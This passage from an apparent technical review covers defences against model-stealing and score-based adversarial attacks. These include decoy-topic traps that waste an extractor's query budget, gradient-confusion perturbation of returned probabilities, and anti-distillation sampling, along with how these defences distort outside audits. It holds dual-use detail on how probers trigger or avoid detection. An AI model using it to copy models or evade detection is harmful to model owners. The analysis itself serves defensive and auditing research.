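Some researchers design defences that don't need to identify the attacker. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, assume that the attacker chooses all the queries in advance and sends them in random order, because such queries resemble ordinary use. Their defence slightly alters the probabilities that all users receive, to push a copy's training in the wrong direction.

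Detection may deter attackers from using guidance without stopping them from copying the model. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, guidance added only about one point of fidelity when the attacker had real photographs, so an attacker with good data would lose little by not using guidance.

### A trap for queries built from answers

In June 2026, Dai and Dong proposed a defence that lets the attacker continue but wastes their query budget. It mainly targets attackers who build new questions from earlier answers. They pick out the names of concepts in each answer, turn them into candidate questions and send the one that their unfinished copy of the model is least able to predict. The owner can therefore influence the next question by changing which concepts an answer mentions.

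The owner prepares 1,500 decoy topics for each field. These are real topics, such as the old medical theory of the four humours, that are of little use for the target's normal tasks. A topic qualifies only if training a test model on 50 questions and answers about it raises the model's benchmark score by at most two percentage points. Each decoy's answer mentions three other decoys.

One defense uses a suspicion score that rises with the length of a question, certain wording and the number of queries in the session. Once the score passes a threshold, the owner adds a sentence to each answer that mentions a decoy topic as if it were related. The prober asks about the decoy next because its copy of the model finds the unfamiliar topic hard to predict. The answer mentions three more decoys, which attract further queries. In a medical test with 200 queries, the owner began adding decoys at the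 fifth query, and 90.5% of later queries were about them.

Dai and Dong also present a proof that this loop uses up the budget. Suppose the prober has m topics waiting and the owner adds k decoys. If the copy finds decoys at least as hard to predict as real topics on average, they argue, each later query has a probability of at least p = k/(m + k) of going to a decoy. They conclude that the expected share of the next n queries spent on decoys is at least

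1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With m = 10, k = 3 and n = 20, the formula gives a 99.5% probability that at least one query goes to a decoy. The printed argument supports only an expected share p of queries going to decoys, which is 23% here. The measured 90.5% is consistent with that weaker result, but not with a guaranteed minimum of 99.5%.

The effect depended on how the prober chose queries. The table gives results for 500 queries on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

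| Source of the next query | Queries spent on decoys | Drop in fidelity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Names in earlier answers | 75.5% | 7.8 |
| A fixed pool, ranked by the copy's uncertainty | 29.8% | 4.4 |
| A list settled in advance | 20.0% | 2.7 |
| New questions where the copy's training loss is high | 15.5% | 2.6 |
| Questions resembling the benchmark's own | 7.7% | 0.9 |

A prober guided by the copy's loss also uses earlier answers, but only to train the copy. It looks for kinds of question the copy still gets wrong and writes more of them. It doesn't take names from the answers, so it asks about a decoy only if the topic matches one of the copy's weaknesses. The lure was active in 83.5% of cases for this prober and 91.2% for the one that follows names, so most of the difference comes from how they respond to the lure, not from how often the owner detects them.

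In another comparison in the same paper, uncertainty sampling from a pool lost 8.3 points of fidelity and following names lost 8.2, so the order in the table is not settled. Fidelity fell from 62.3% to 54.1% for following names and from 47.2% to 43.4% for random queries. The trap therefore reduced the advantage of guidance from 15 points to 11, but guided queries still did much better than random ones. Most of the attacks on language models that Liu and colleagues benchmarked don't build queries from answers, so the trap would probably affect them less.

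The evidence that ordinary users are safe is weaker than it looks. The lure was never active in 500 simulated sessions, but each had only 50 queries, too few to reach the threshold under the printed formula. Attackers couldn't reach it by their fifth query under that formula either, yet the paper reports that the lure began at that point, so the experiments apparently used a different score or different settings.

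### Misleading scores

Searches for adversarial examples, such as Square Attack, rely on the gap between the two highest probabilities. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October 2026, alters the returned probabilities so that this gap becomes a poor guide. It doesn't retrain the model or change its top label.

Let g(x) be the true gap for image x and g̃(x) the gap that the prober sees. The defence looks for altered probabilities that make

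∇g(x)·∇g̃(x)

as small as possible, while limiting the total change to the probabilities. If the product is negative, a step that seems to narrow the gap fastest actually widens it. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the defence uses an approximation. It always alters the same image's scores in the same way, so the prober can't average out the error by repeating a query.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% and the running-guess method's from 98.0% to 28.1%. On ImageNet, it cut Square Attack's success rate against a vision transformer from 97.9% to 33.8%, although an older defence reduced it further, to 26.7%.

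The paper's query counts cover only successful attacks. For Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the average fell from 112 to 11 because the attack still succeeded mainly on the easiest images. If each failed attack used all 1,000 queries, the average over all images, including failures, rose from about 118 to 696. The attacker would then need about 2,270 queries for each image that fooled the classifier, compared with 119 before.

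If the two gradients differ by an angle θ, a very small random change has probability θ/180° of appearing helpful when it is harmful, or the reverse. During Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the average angle was 25° to 28°, so the attack would misjudge about 15% of such changes. That seems too few to explain the whole drop in success. A direction 27° off still captures 79% of the gradient's squared length, so a method that follows gradients should lose only about a fifth of its progress per step. Some searches may instead get stuck at minima that exist only in the altered scores.

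Ordinary users get the same top label as before, but inference takes about 15% longer and the probabilities are less reliable, which matters to a user who sends only uncertain cases to a human. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average. If the whole reduction came from the top class, its probability would fall by 29 points, for instance from 90% to 61%.

The paper also tested two attacks adapted to such defences. Against the vision transformer, the better one succeeded on 30.1% of images, less than the 33.8% reported for the ordinary Square Attack, so this was not a demanding test.

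### Auditors and agreed access

An auditor's guided queries can look like an attack. The fairness audit by Hartmann and colleagues queries texts on which its surrogates disagree, which is also a way to copy a classifier. An auditor who sends pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex produces clusters of similar queries, as the approaching cars did in the PRADA tests. A few hundred long questions in one session would activate the lure under Dai and Dong's printed formula. The PRADA paper and Dai and Dong's paper tested for false alarms on simulated ordinary users, not on auditors.

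An auditor will notice being blocked but may not notice altered answers, which then enter the results. Gradient confusion would affect an audit that uses probabilities, such as active testing of the logarithmic loss, but not one that counts wrong labels for a fixed set of images. If the reported probability of the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.61, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.49. Importance weights can't correct this, because they account only for how the auditor chose the queries. A guided audit also uses the altered answers to train the surrogate that chooses later queries.

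Defences can affect an audit even if each answer is normal. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives similar questions from different accounts the same random numbers, while answers within each account stay independent. This makes pooled answers less useful for training a copy of the model. Suppose ten auditors each send the same prompt 40 times from their own accounts to estimate how often it fails. They may all receive the same 40 replies. With a failure rate of 5%, the standard error would then be 3.4 percentage points, but the auditors would calculate 1.1 because they would treat all 400 replies as independent.

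Some owners limit the scores they return to all users. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2022 that OpenAI's interface returned only the top 2% of probabilities and AI21's only the top 0.03%. They argue that this makes models harder to steal but also less transparent to outsiders.

An agreement on audit access could remove most of these problems. The owner could exempt the auditor's accounts from detection, return unaltered scores and disclose any dependence between accounts. But an owner who knows which queries come from the auditor could give the auditor better answers than other users get.

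To check whether the owner treats the audit account differently, the agreement could allow the auditor to send the same random sample of queries through the audit account and through ordinary accounts that the owner can't identify. With 1,000 queries by each route and a failure rate near 5%, the difference between the two failure rates has a standard error of at most about one percentage point, so a gap of more than two points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The ordinary accounts also show how the owner's defences affect the answers users get.

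Journalists and other third-party auditors often have no such agreement. Random sampling and fixed query sets have an advantage for them, because an altered answer can distort the result but can't affect which queries they send later.
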